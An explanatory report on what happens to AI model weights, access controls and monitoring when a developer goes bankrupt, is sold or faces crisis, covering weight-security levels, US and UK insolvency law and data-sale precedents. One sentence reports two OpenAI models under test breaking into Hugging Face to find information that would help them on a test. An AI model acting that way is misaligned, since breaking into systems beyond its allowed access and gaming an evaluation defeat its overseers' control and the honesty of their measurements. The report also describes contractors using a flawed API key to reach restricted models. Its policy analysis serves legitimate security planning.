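# What happens to AI model weights and oversight when a developer collapses, is sold or is caught in a crisis

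## What has to keep working when an AI developer is in crisis?

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can then run the model. The companies that train the strongest models (*developers*) mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the models over the internet. They monitor how customers use the models, cut off those who misuse them, and restrict which employees can read or copy the weights.

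That work needs staff, money, cloud accounts and legal authority. Bankruptcy, a sale of the company, mass layoffs or a war can take these away from a developer. The model's weights file usually survives, and it works just as well for the next holder.

A developer has *oversight continuity* if its access controls and monitoring keep working through a crisis and somebody still has the authority to act on what they reveal. *Access controls* are the accounts, keys, permissions and approvals that determine who can read, copy or change the weights. *Monitoring* is the logging, automated checking and human review that the developer uses to detect theft, misuse or dangerous model behaviour.

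### The file and its copies

Nearly all the cost of a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fill in), which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights themselves.

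The file of weights is big, though not by the standards of a data centre. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in a little over 13 minutes, or about 27 minutes at two bytes per weight. Over a link of 10 megabits per second, the same terabyte takes more than nine days, which is why some security proposals use hardware to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. The delay helps only if somebody checks the logs before the transfer finishes. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

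A developer never has just one copy. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection:

- the cluster of machines that trains the model
- the research environment, where staff modify and study it
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- the servers that answer customers' requests
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation, such as a licensee, runs the model itself.

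Backups add more copies of the weights, and a developer that rents its computing keeps many copies in a cloud company's buildings. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also mentions copies on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this practice to become less common. An attacker who steals one forgotten, weakly protected copy has the weights, however well the others are protected, and RAND counts such extra copies as a separate route of attack. Whoever takes charge of a failing developer therefore needs an inventory of copies early on, and the engineers who made the copies are best able to draw it up.

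Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once it has left the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert nominees from more than 30 countries, says that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down a model that its developer published on purpose, which deters casual users. But anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and post it again. The same is true of a private file that leaks, or that a licensee keeps after its licence ends. A former holder that deletes its copy has no good way to prove that it kept no others.

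### Protections inside the file and around it

Some protection is built into the weights. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights will refuse them too. But as Bengio and colleagues explain, a person with the file can retrain the model on harmful examples or undo the earlier safety training. A sturdier method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. They report that this can be ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. It remains uncertain how well any of these methods would withstand a determined attacker.

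The other safeguards run outside the model, on systems that the developer operates, so a copy on someone else's machines lacks them. A 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists several for its more capable models: classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, later review of logs, access controls, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, intelligence on likely attackers, and rapid response. The developer can also ban accounts, limit how many requests a customer may send, and repair a fault for every user at once.

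These outer layers can fail even at a healthy company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two failures on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The missing filters went unnoticed because Anthropic's first risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Separately, a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so this was a failure of access control rather than theft. The alert came from an outside tip in April 2026, and such a tip helps only if the company still employs someone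 to read it and someone who can revoke the key.

### How well developers guard weights in normal times

The security of model weights is usually measured against five cumulative levels that RAND defined in 2024, each by the attacker it should stop. For this work, RAND interviewed some 30 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
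|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only; funds for rapid incident response; qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; continuing human review of such access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; vetting of investors |
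| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; no means of recovering a lost key |

Much of the right-hand column is recurring work. SL2 already requires money for incident response and round-the-clock staff, so a developer that stops paying its security team drops below SL2 whatever hardware it owns. At SL5, the risk is that security measures lock out the developer itself. If there is no way to recover a key, a company that loses its last key-holder also loses the weights. That protects the weights from theft, but it hurts creditors who hoped to sell the model and customers who depend on it.

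RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

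Developers have since written weight security into their policies, which is easier than reaching a given security level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frontier safety policies then published. All except the South Korean company Naver's included provisions on weight security. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to withstanding crime syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

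Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic states that it cannot commit to this alone. For chemical and biological risks, it plans to maintain or improve its existing in-house standard, ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it promises ambitious security research and more complete internal logging. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that a developer that met the strictest terms while its rivals did not might fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. Whether or not that argument is right, competition affects the level of protection even at a company with plenty of money.

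SL5 is still some way off. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make the level available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then switch to it within six months. They report that current AI chips don't meet its requirements, and they leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judged in *AI Security Priorities* that AI adoption was still pulling further ahead of readiness to secure it, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Some of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security assessments, as they disclose, but their assessment agrees with the other sources.

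### The record on theft so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026. However, RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Several events of 2026 could be mistaken for weight theft. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Distillation extracts a model's abilities without taking its weights. In July two OpenAI models under test broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to look for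 information that would help them on a test, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Know-how can also leak without any file being taken. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that techniques for building better models are found in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on. Staff who leave take that knowledge with them even if every copy of the weights remains with the developer.

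The lack of publicly reported thefts is weaker evidence that model weights are secure than it seems. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the state attacks they knew of never became public, and most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Discovery also depends on monitoring, so a developer that has let its security team go could have its weights stolen and never find out.

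### What the protection runs on

The most obvious need is staff to review alerts, patch software, respond to tips and decide whether an unusual transfer is theft or legitimate work. Automated checks can reduce how much they have to review, but someone still has to follow up on what the checks flag.

Monitoring often depends on the developer paying its cloud bill, because it runs on the same rented machines as the model. If the developer stops paying, the provider can suspend the account, which takes both the public service and its logs offline. That ends misuse through the public service, but a licensee's copy keeps running without the developer monitoring it.

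Keys and certificates need regular attention too. Encryption keys unlock the stored weights. Certificates, which let machines prove their identity to one another, expire on a fixed date. If nobody renews one, a server may lose contact with the system that collects its logs. When people leave, an administrator who knows which keys they held has to withdraw those keys.

The last requirement is that someone has the legal authority to suspend a customer, order the deletion of a copy, or refuse a prospective buyer who asks to inspect the weights. Strict controls make this more important. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people for critical operations on protected models. The rule is a sound defence against a rogue insider, but if one of the two has resigned, either the operation stops or someone overrides the rule.

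The table sets the four crises against these needs. It shows the typical pressure, and individual cases will differ.

| Crisis | Staff | Cloud bills | Keys and certificates | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Often lost, as pay becomes uncertain | At risk: cash is short and creditors compete for it | At risk: they lapse if nobody renews them | Restricted: major decisions come under a court |
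| Acquisition | Partly lost: some join the buyer, others leave | Usually kept: the buyer pays | At risk during the handover | Passes to the buyer |
| Mass layoffs | Lost, sometimes within a day | Kept | At risk: leavers may hold them or know how to renew them | Kept, with fewer people to carry out orders |
| War | At risk: people flee or cannot reach the site | Money kept, but the data centre may be down | At risk: the hardware that stores keys may be out of reach | At risk: a government may override the company |

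Which losses occur together matters more than how many there are in each row. Mass layoffs take away little besides people, but they may leave the model the most exposed of the four cases, because the servers keep running, customers stay connected and keys remain valid while few people are watching. An unpaid cloud bill does more visible damage but may be safer, because the model stops along with the monitoring.

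In an acquisition, professionals may keep control of the weights throughout, but the new owner can order them to grant access. RAND includes investor vetting at SL4, which reflects a similar worry about people with influence over a company. Its catalogue of attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which passwords and log reviews do little to stop.

Bankruptcy makes all four needs harder to meet, and its effect on authority is the least intuitive. A chief executive who could have ordered a model deleted last week may now need a judge's permission, because the weights have become property that could help pay the company's debts.

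## Who controls the weights after a bankruptcy filing?

When a US company files a bankruptcy petition with a federal court, it becomes the *debtor*, and everything it owns goes into the *bankruptcy estate*, the pool of property available to pay its creditors. This happens immediately, before any judge has held a hearing. Under section 541 of the bankruptcy title of the U.S. Code (2011), the estate covers all the debtor's interests in property, "wherever located and by whomever held", so it includes weights on a rented server as well as those on the company's own machines.

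Under section 541, a contract can't keep property out of the estate by forbidding its transfer, or by giving it to someone else if the company becomes insolvent. This limits safety planning, because a developer can't use such a clause to pass its weights to a trusted institute on the day it files for bankruptcy. But the estate gets only the rights the debtor had. If a company had permission to use a model only for medical research, bankruptcy doesn't let it use the model for advertising.

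### What kind of property weights are

Weights fit poorly into the usual categories of intellectual property. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Baker Donelson, the law commonly protects weights as *trade secrets*, if it protects them at all. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Those steps cost money, and companies in distress have often cut their security spending and staff. A debtor that lays off the people guarding its weights may therefore weaken its legal claim to them and reduce the price creditors can hope to get for them.

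Many models also derive from someone else's. A company can *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on its own data. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, explains that a debtor in this position often holds the adjusted weights but has only contract rights to the underlying model. A debtor that buys access to a model over the internet has no weights to sell. The paper deliberately leaves out companies that both develop a model and run it for customers. These companies' weights matter most for safety, and their ownership should be easier to establish.

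Even that developer may have trouble over its training data. No court has decided whether a model becomes unusable when the licence for its training data ends, according to *The New Distressed Asset*, an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane. More broadly, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (June 2026) found virtually no cases that show how courts will treat AI assets. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai's parent company, filed in Delaware in June 2025, mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its AI. The rest of this section therefore largely applies general rules to a new kind of property, and judges may apply them differently.

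### Who can give orders about the weights

In a *Chapter 11* bankruptcy, which aims to reorganise the business or sell it while it is still running, the existing managers normally stay on. In *Chapter 7*, a *trustee* replaces them, sells any assets worth selling and distributes the proceeds. The business usually stops operating, though the court may let the trustee run it for a while.

A case can move quickly from Chapter 11 to Chapter 7. Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, filed under Chapter 11 in October 1981 and converted its case to a Chapter 7 liquidation the next month, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted. For an AI developer, such a conversion would transfer authority from the people who know where the copies of the weights are to a trustee who might not know what to ask for.

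Under section 363 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, whoever runs the debtor's business can carry on ordinary business without asking the court. For a developer, this plausibly covers serving customers, banning an abusive account, replacing encryption keys and paying engineers. Anything out of the ordinary requires notice to creditors and an opportunity for a hearing. Selling the model clearly requires both, and deleting it almost certainly does too, because that destroys something creditors could have sold. Publishing the weights is harder to classify if the company has always released its models that way, though a creditor hoping to sell exclusive rights would surely object.

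In an emergency, managers therefore take less legal risk by restricting access than by destroying anything. If they discover an intruder at night, they can disconnect the servers without asking permission. Deleting the last copy of the weights without a court order would be legally risky, even if it were the safest option.

### The automatic stay and the cloud account

The filing also triggers the *automatic stay*, a freeze on most action against the debtor and its property. Section 362 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code stops creditors from suing over debts from before the filing, seizing assets or pressing for payment. It also bars anyone from taking control of estate property.

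The creditor best placed to do so is often the cloud provider, which may be owed money and may hold the only copy of the weights. The table shows the provider's likely position, but this depends on the contract, and courts have not yet ruled on most of these questions for weights.

| What the provider does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Locks the account over unpaid bills before the filing | Usually lawful, if the contract allows it |
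| Leaves that account locked after the filing | Not in itself a breach of the ban on controlling estate property |
| Locks the account after the filing to force payment of old bills | The stay forbids it |
| Ends the contract because the customer is bankrupt | Unlawful in most cases |
| Withholds service because new bills go unpaid | A strong case, but safer with the court's permission |
| Deletes, copies or sells the weights | The stay forbids it while the weights belong to the estate, unless the court gives permission |

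The rule on accounts that are already locked comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago v. Fulton* (2021). The city had impounded cars over unpaid fines and kept them after their owners filed for bankruptcy. The Court held that merely keeping the property didn't breach the ban, which covers only affirmative acts that disturb the status quo. According to an article on JD Supra, the Court left open a different remedy, in which the debtor asks the bankruptcy court to order the property's return under section 542.

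By analogy, a developer that files for bankruptcy while its cloud account still works is in a much better position than one that files the day after its provider suspends the account. The second developer may have to litigate for access to its own weights. While its logs were offline, it also couldn't check whether anyone had copied the weights before the suspension.

The cloud provider is entitled to payment for continuing its service. To keep the contract for good, the debtor must *assume* it under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, which requires it to pay the arrears and give adequate assurance that it will perform in future. The debtor can also *reject* the contract, which counts as a breach and gives the provider a claim for damages. In Chapter 7, the law treats the contract as rejected if the trustee doesn't assume it within 60 days and the court grants no extension.

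The weights then remain on the machines of a provider that has no contract to store them. The stay still protects them as estate property, so a cautious provider would preserve them and ask the judge what to do. The stay does not require the provider to watch the logs or investigate a suspicious login.

Some companies might try to claim stronger protection. US bankruptcy law has special rules on utility service, and Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) raises the possibility of classifying AI vendors as utilities or as "critical vendors", suppliers that a debtor can't do without. A developer could make a similar argument about its cloud provider. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, and the developer would still need money to pay for continued service.

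### Who decides whether the security team gets paid

A developer that has borrowed heavily may have pledged everything it owns to its lender, including its bank balance. Section 363 then prevents it from spending that cash unless the lender consents or the court authorises the spending. The lender can demand *adequate protection*, a safeguard against its collateral losing value, and the developer must prove that it has provided this. Lenders usually consent on condition that the developer follows a detailed budget, often covering 13 weeks. If the budget doesn't include monitoring, the managers can't decide on their own to pay for it.

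A lender has good reason to pay engineers who control access to the weights, because a leak could leave the model worth very little at auction. It has less reason to pay people who check whether customers are using the model to write malware or plan attacks. Their work mainly protects outsiders and may add little to the sale price.

Suppose a developer files under Chapter 11 with $12 million in cash, all of it pledged to one lender. It spends $6 million a month, of which $4 million goes to computing, $0.5 million to the security and monitoring team, and $1.5 million to other staff and lawyers. Customers pay it $2 million a month, so it loses $4 million a month and its cash lasts three months.

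| Time | Cash at the end | Who decides on the security team's pay | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before filing | $12 million | Chief executive and board | Their own priorities |
| Month 1 | $8 million | Managers propose a budget; the lender consents or the judge decides | Wages earned before the filing are an old debt, so paying them needs the court's permission |
| Month 2 | $4 million | Managers, within the approved budget | The lender presses for cuts to misuse monitoring |
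| Month 3 | $0 | Managers, within the approved budget | Staff leave before the sale |
| Month 4, if the model sells | The buyer's money | The buyer | The buyer may not want the team |
| Months 4 and 5, if it doesn't sell and the case converts to Chapter 7 | $0 | The trustee, if the court allows continued operation | There is no money unless somebody advances it |
| Month 6, still unsold | $0 | In practice, nobody | The cloud contract has lapsed after 60 days |

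Dismissing the whole security team would reduce the monthly loss to $3.5 million and make the cash last about 3.4 months, which is less than two weeks longer. If half the computing goes into training new models, pausing that work would reduce the monthly loss to $2 million and make the cash last six months. Those figures together would give a judge good grounds for keeping the team in the budget, but somebody has to present them. The lender, the other creditors and the managers all have lawyers at the hearing, while the people a leak would harm probably have nobody to represent them unless a regulator appears.

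If the developer had pledged no collateral, its managers could keep paying the team as an ordinary expense until the money ran out. They could also look for a new loan to keep the company going, but Chafetz and colleagues expect this to be difficult when it's unclear who owns the AI assets. A lender wants to know that it can take the model if the company doesn't repay.

### Selling the weights

The usual way to raise money from a model is a *section 363 sale*, which a court approves after notice and a hearing. The sale often involves an auction, in which the first bidder, called the *stalking horse bidder*, sets the minimum price. Rival bidders want to test the model before buying it, and giving any of them the weights file rather than supervised access creates another copy to account for.

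Section 363 allows a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property under any of five conditions, such as when the holder of the interest consents or the price exceeds the total value of the liens (lenders' claims on the property). The old lenders then can't pursue the buyer for the model. A lender can also bid with the debt it is owed instead of cash, so one owed $30 million could bid up to that amount for the weights and end up holding them, even if it has never run a secure data centre.

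The practice guide *Use, Sale or Lease of Assets or Property* lists the interests of the estate and its creditors, and the buyer's good faith, among the factors judges consider besides price. Section 363 also has a special procedure for personal data, sometimes with an independent ombudsman, but it has no test of whether the buyer can keep a dangerous model secure. A debtor can ask the court to favour a safer bidder, which is easiest to justify when that bidder also offers the most money.

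A bankruptcy sale can leave little time for outside objections. If the sale needs notification under US merger law, the waiting period normally ends 15 days after the authorities receive the notice, unless it is extended. Once a good-faith buyer has completed the purchase, a successful appeal doesn't undo the sale unless a court had put it on hold. With weights, there is also a practical reason to object early, because a court that reversed the sale couldn't be sure of recovering every copy.

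A "free and clear" sale can protect the buyer from claims over what the debtor did in the past, but Spencer Fane warns that it doesn't necessarily cover the buyer's own later use of a model trained on unlicensed material. The sale also doesn't oblige the buyer to keep the developer's voluntary safety policy. If creditors or regulators want the old limits on access to continue, they need to get those limits written into the purchase agreement or the court's order.

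### Licences in both directions

A developer that built on another company's model needs to keep its licence to that model. Bankruptcy law generally lets a debtor keep or transfer a contract even if the contract forbids transfer, and it overrides most clauses that end a contract because of bankruptcy. An important exception covers contracts that other law makes personal to the original parties, and courts have put many non-exclusive patent and copyright licences in this group. If the developer's licence is one of these, the owner of the base model can refuse to let a buyer take it over.

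Courts disagree about whether the debtor can even keep such a licence for its own use. Morgan Lewis sets out the split:

- In the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, the debtor can't keep a licence that it would be unable to transfer, even if it has no plan to transfer it.
- In the First and Fifth Circuits, the debtor can keep the licence unless it actually intends to transfer it.
- The bankruptcy court in Manhattan has let a debtor's managers keep such a licence, but not a trustee.

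California is in the Ninth Circuit and Delaware is in the Third, so many AI companies would face the strictest version of the rule. If a company's product is a fine-tuned copy of a licensed model, the base model's owner may in effect decide whether the business survives. The owner could also refuse, for safety reasons, to license a buyer it doesn't trust.

The position reverses when the bankrupt developer granted the licence. The U.S. Congress added section 365(n) in 1988 to protect licensees of intellectual property, which it defined to include trade secrets. If the debtor rejects the licence, the licensee can keep its existing rights for the rest of the licence's term as long as it keeps paying royalties. Baker Donelson thinks that a licence to weights held as trade secrets would probably qualify, and that these rights generally survive a section 363 sale.

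A licensee's rights depend on its contract. If the contract entitles it to a copy of the weights, it can require the trustee to supply one, or get one from a third party that holds a copy for licensees. A customer that bought only online access can't use section 365(n) to obtain the weights. A licensee that keeps its rights after the contract is rejected can't force the bankrupt developer to keep its other promises, such as supplying safety updates or reviewing logs. The licence's limits on use still apply, but there may be nobody left to check that the licensee follows them.

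### When nobody wants to buy

Some models won't sell, perhaps because better ones have overtaken them or because doubts about ownership deter bidders, but storing and securing them still costs money. Under Section 554 (U.S. Code, *Abandonment of property of the estate*, 2023), a trustee may abandon property that is a burden to the estate or of inconsequential value to it. The property then leaves the estate and, as Best Best & Krieger's *A Bankruptcy Trustee's Power to Abandon Property of the Estate* explains, ownership reverts to the debtor. By then the debtor may be an empty company with no staff.

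If the debtor listed the weights among its assets and the trustee did nothing with them, they normally go back to the debtor by default when the case closes. A copy that nobody listed stays in the estate after the case ends, although there is no longer a trustee looking after it. The U.S. Code (2024) has a separate bankruptcy section on disposing of patient records, but none on AI models.

### Public-safety limits on the debtor

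A company in bankruptcy must still obey the law. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires trustees and any managers who stay on in Chapter 11 to operate the property according to valid state law, as its owner would have to. If a state required developers to restrict access to certain weights, that duty would continue after the filing.

Regulators can also keep acting despite the automatic stay. Section 362 exempts actions by governments, and by organisations acting under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to enforce "police and regulatory power", including by enforcing court judgments that don't demand money. According to legislative notes reproduced with the U.S. Code, this exception should be read narrowly, to cover public health and safety but not a government's own financial interest in the property. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual* lists two tests courts use, one about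 financial interest and the other about public policy. *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (Kotler and Heaton, 2026) discusses a recent application of the exception in the 2025 Pennsylvania case of Black Diamond Energy of Delaware.

An attorney general could therefore try to stop a bankrupt developer from offering a model that breaks a state safety law. A regulator's order to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data would probably fit the exception too. A state that wanted to seize the weights to cover unpaid fines would probably have to wait with the other creditors. The regulator always needs a law to enforce. Even then, an order to hire guards achieves little if the estate has no money to pay them.

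The main limit on abandonment comes from the bankruptcy case of Quanta, the waste-oil company. Its New Jersey site held more than 400,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, toxic chemicals that can cause cancer, and its New York site held 70,000 gallons in leaking containers. The trustee couldn't sell the New York site, so he abandoned it, then removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York had to spend about $2.5 million cleaning up most of the contamination.

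The case reached the Supreme Court as *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). The Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". A bankruptcy court that permits abandonment must set conditions that adequately protect the public. The majority called this exception narrow. It covers laws aimed at "imminent and identifiable harm", but not speculative future violations.

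The biggest obstacle to applying *Midlantic* to weights is likely to be the need for a specific law. In that case, New York and New Jersey could point to rules on hazardous waste. A state objecting to the abandonment of a model would need a rule that requires the holder to secure or destroy it. Without such a rule, *Midlantic* is of little help to the state, however dangerous the model.

Even if such a law existed, the state would have to identify the hazard, which it couldn't do for most models. Its case would be strongest for a model whose developer had tested it and recorded that it gives real help to people trying to make biological weapons. That record would help establish the hazard, though less fully than measurements of PCBs did for Quanta's oil.

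The state would find it harder to show that the danger is imminent. Oil can leak by itself, whereas weights do no harm until someone copies or runs them, so a trustee could call the danger speculative. The state could reply that the *Midlantic* majority also objected to the removal of security measures that kept out intruders, vandals and fire. Much would depend on how the weights are stored and who can access them. An encrypted file whose keys no longer exist poses almost no risk, but a file in a cloud account that dozens of former employees can still open is much more like an unguarded oil tank.

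Justice Rehnquist's dissent would help the state in one respect. He thought that notifying the authorities was enough in almost all cases, because they could provide security themselves. That is less true of weights, since officials can fence off a site but can't readily secure a cloud account without help from the trustee or the provider. Rehnquist left room for an exception where abandonment creates an emergency that only the trustee can prevent, and discussed the example of dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. Deleting the known copies of a worthless model would also cost very little, whereas cleaning up the oil cost millions. A judge could reasonably require deletion before abandonment, although the trustee would first have to find the copies.

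*Midlantic* limits when a trustee can abandon property, but not who can buy it. A trustee can therefore sell the weights to a careless buyer for $50,000 instead of abandoning them. The buyer must then obey any safety laws that apply to holders of the model, which is a safeguard only if such laws exist.

### Administration in the UK

The closest UK equivalent to Chapter 11 is *administration*, under the Insolvency Act 1986. An *administrator*, who is a licensed insolvency practitioner, takes control from the managers on the first day and decides whether to keep paying the security team. The administrator can usually sell assets without a court's approval, sometimes within hours of appointment, so a model could change hands before outsiders know it is for sale. UK law protects a company more explicitly than US law does against losing its cloud services. Since 2015, suppliers of data storage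 and processing have been barred from making an administrator pay old bills as a condition of continued service, though they can ask the administrator to guarantee new ones personally. Regulators have less freedom than in the United States. In *Environment Agency v Clark* (2000), which concerned a waste company, the Court of Appeal held that even a criminal prosecution needs the administrator's consent or the court's permission.

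## What have earlier bankruptcy sales of personal data shown?

Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has had a special procedure for selling personal data, which Congress created after a failed toy retailer tried to sell its customer list. The law has no such procedure for model weights. Sales of personal data before and since 2005 are the nearest precedents, because the debtors held something that could harm people outside the deal between a company and its creditors.

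### Toysmart and the promise never to share

Toysmart.com sold educational toys online. Its privacy policy assured customers that their information "will never be shared with a third party", according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. In May 2000 the company announced that it was closing, then offered its customer list for sale. Its records included children's names and birthdates. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, alerted the FTC, which sued to stop the sale, alleging that Toysmart had deceived its customers. Computerworld's *FTC settles Toysmart* reported that attorneys general from 39 states objected in the bankruptcy court.

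The FTC settled that July, on terms that allowed a sale only under strict conditions:

- The buyer had to take the whole website, not the list alone.
- It had to be in a related market and accept Toysmart's obligations to customers.
- It had to follow the old privacy policy, and get customers' active consent (*opt-in*) before using their existing data in new ways.
- If the court approved no such sale or reorganisation within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data.

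The commissioners approved this by only 3–2. Orson Swindle, who voted against, thought any sale would break the promise, since "'never' really means never". Sheila Anthony, the other dissenter, doubted that a buyer's similarity to Toysmart was a good substitute for asking the customers. The states also believed any sale would break the promise, according to ClickZ's *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*.

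Toysmart never sold the list. In January 2001, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have it destroyed (*FTC vs. Toysmart*, 2001). The judge required Toysmart's lawyers to keep the list until creditors' claims were settled and then destroy it, so Disney never received a copy. A government or a charity could likewise offer to pay creditors to have a dangerous model destroyed, and they would have no financial reason to refuse if the offer matched the best bid. For a model that other companies want, that would cost far more than $50,000.

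### The 2005 rules

Senator Patrick Leahy cited Toysmart when he argued for new rules, which Congress passed in 2005. The rules define *personally identifiable information*, limit its sale and create the *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent person who advises the court on such sales. The definition covers details such as names, home addresses, email addresses and card numbers that people give a company when they obtain a product or service for personal or household use. It also covers other information about an identified person that would let someone contact or identify them.

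Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code limits sales of personal data only if the debtor told people that it would not transfer their data to unaffiliated parties, and if that policy was in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The debtor can then sell the data if the sale is consistent with the policy, perhaps because the policy makes an exception for a sale of the whole business. Otherwise, an ombudsman must be involved, and the court must approve the sale after considering the circumstances and finding that nobody has shown the sale would violate other law.

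The limit therefore does not apply to a company that promised its customers nothing, and companies that made strict promises face the most scrutiny. This gives companies a reason to loosen their privacy policies before they file for bankruptcy, which Bradley, in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*, called "an invitation for mischief".

### What the ombudsman can and cannot do

When the court needs an ombudsman, it orders the United States Trustee to appoint one at least seven days before the hearing, under section 332 of the Code (reproduced in FindLaw, 2024). The United States Trustee is a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, not the trustee who runs a debtor's estate. The ombudsman can speak at the hearing and advise the judge on the privacy policy, what customers could lose or gain, and ways to reduce the harm.

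The ombudsman can't veto a sale. According to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, the ombudsman also can't ask to join a case or check afterwards that the buyer keeps its promises. The estate pays the fees, so creditors and managers have a reason to avoid an appointment. The note cites Bradley's data on cases from 2005 to mid-2020, in which the median ombudsman worked about 30 hours and charged about $13,900. Many reports copied large parts of earlier ones and recommended the Toysmart conditions again. An expert who had to judge how dangerous a model was, or test a bidder's security, would need much more than 30 hours.

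Judges can appoint an ombudsman even when the Bankruptcy Code doesn't require it. A judge did so in the 2022 bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender with data on about 600,000 customers. The ombudsman spent about 230 hours, charged about $127,000 and recommended measures specific to the case, such as leaving out some inactive accounts.

Buyers often resist such measures. When the bookseller Borders was selling its customer data to its rival Barnes & Noble in 2011, the ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble first get customers' consent for some of the data. Barnes & Noble replied that the suggestions "would destroy the value of the transaction", because most customers would never answer.

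### RadioShack: selling less

RadioShack, an electronics chain, filed for bankruptcy in February 2015 with about 117 million customer records. Texas argued that selling them would break the company's privacy policies and so violate consumer protection law, and 37 other state attorneys general raised similar concerns, according to Carlton Fields' *RadioShack's Consumer Data*. Apple and AT&T also objected. They argued that their contracts with RadioShack prohibited it from selling data on people who had bought their products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Agreement Reached on Sale of Consumer Data in RadioShack Bankruptcy*.

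The parties settled after three days of mediation, in which the ombudsman took part. Their terms appear in RadioShack's *Notice of Agreement Regarding Sale of Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2015):

| Data | What RadioShack offered | What the buyer could have |
|---|---|---|
| Names and postal addresses | About 67 million | Included, with a right to opt out |
| Email addresses | About 8.5 million | Only those active in the two years before the filing |
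| Phone numbers | Included | None |
| Details of purchases | 21 types | 7 types, from the previous five years |

Customers with email addresses had seven days to opt out before RadioShack transferred their data. RadioShack had to destroy the records of anyone who opted out or whose email bounced, and certify that it had. The buyer, General Wireless, accepted the old privacy policy, including its ban on selling the data to anyone else. CNN's *RadioShack sale protects most customer data* (2015) put the price of the whole sale at $26.2 million, which covered many items besides customer data.

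Two details of the agreement are relevant to model weights. RadioShack had once collected social security numbers but had not kept them, so nobody had to argue about selling them. A developer that deletes old models while solvent leaves fewer for a trustee to find. But RadioShack had to keep some records it would otherwise have destroyed, because they might be evidence in a lawsuit. A court could require a developer to preserve a model for the same reason, even when deleting it would be safer.

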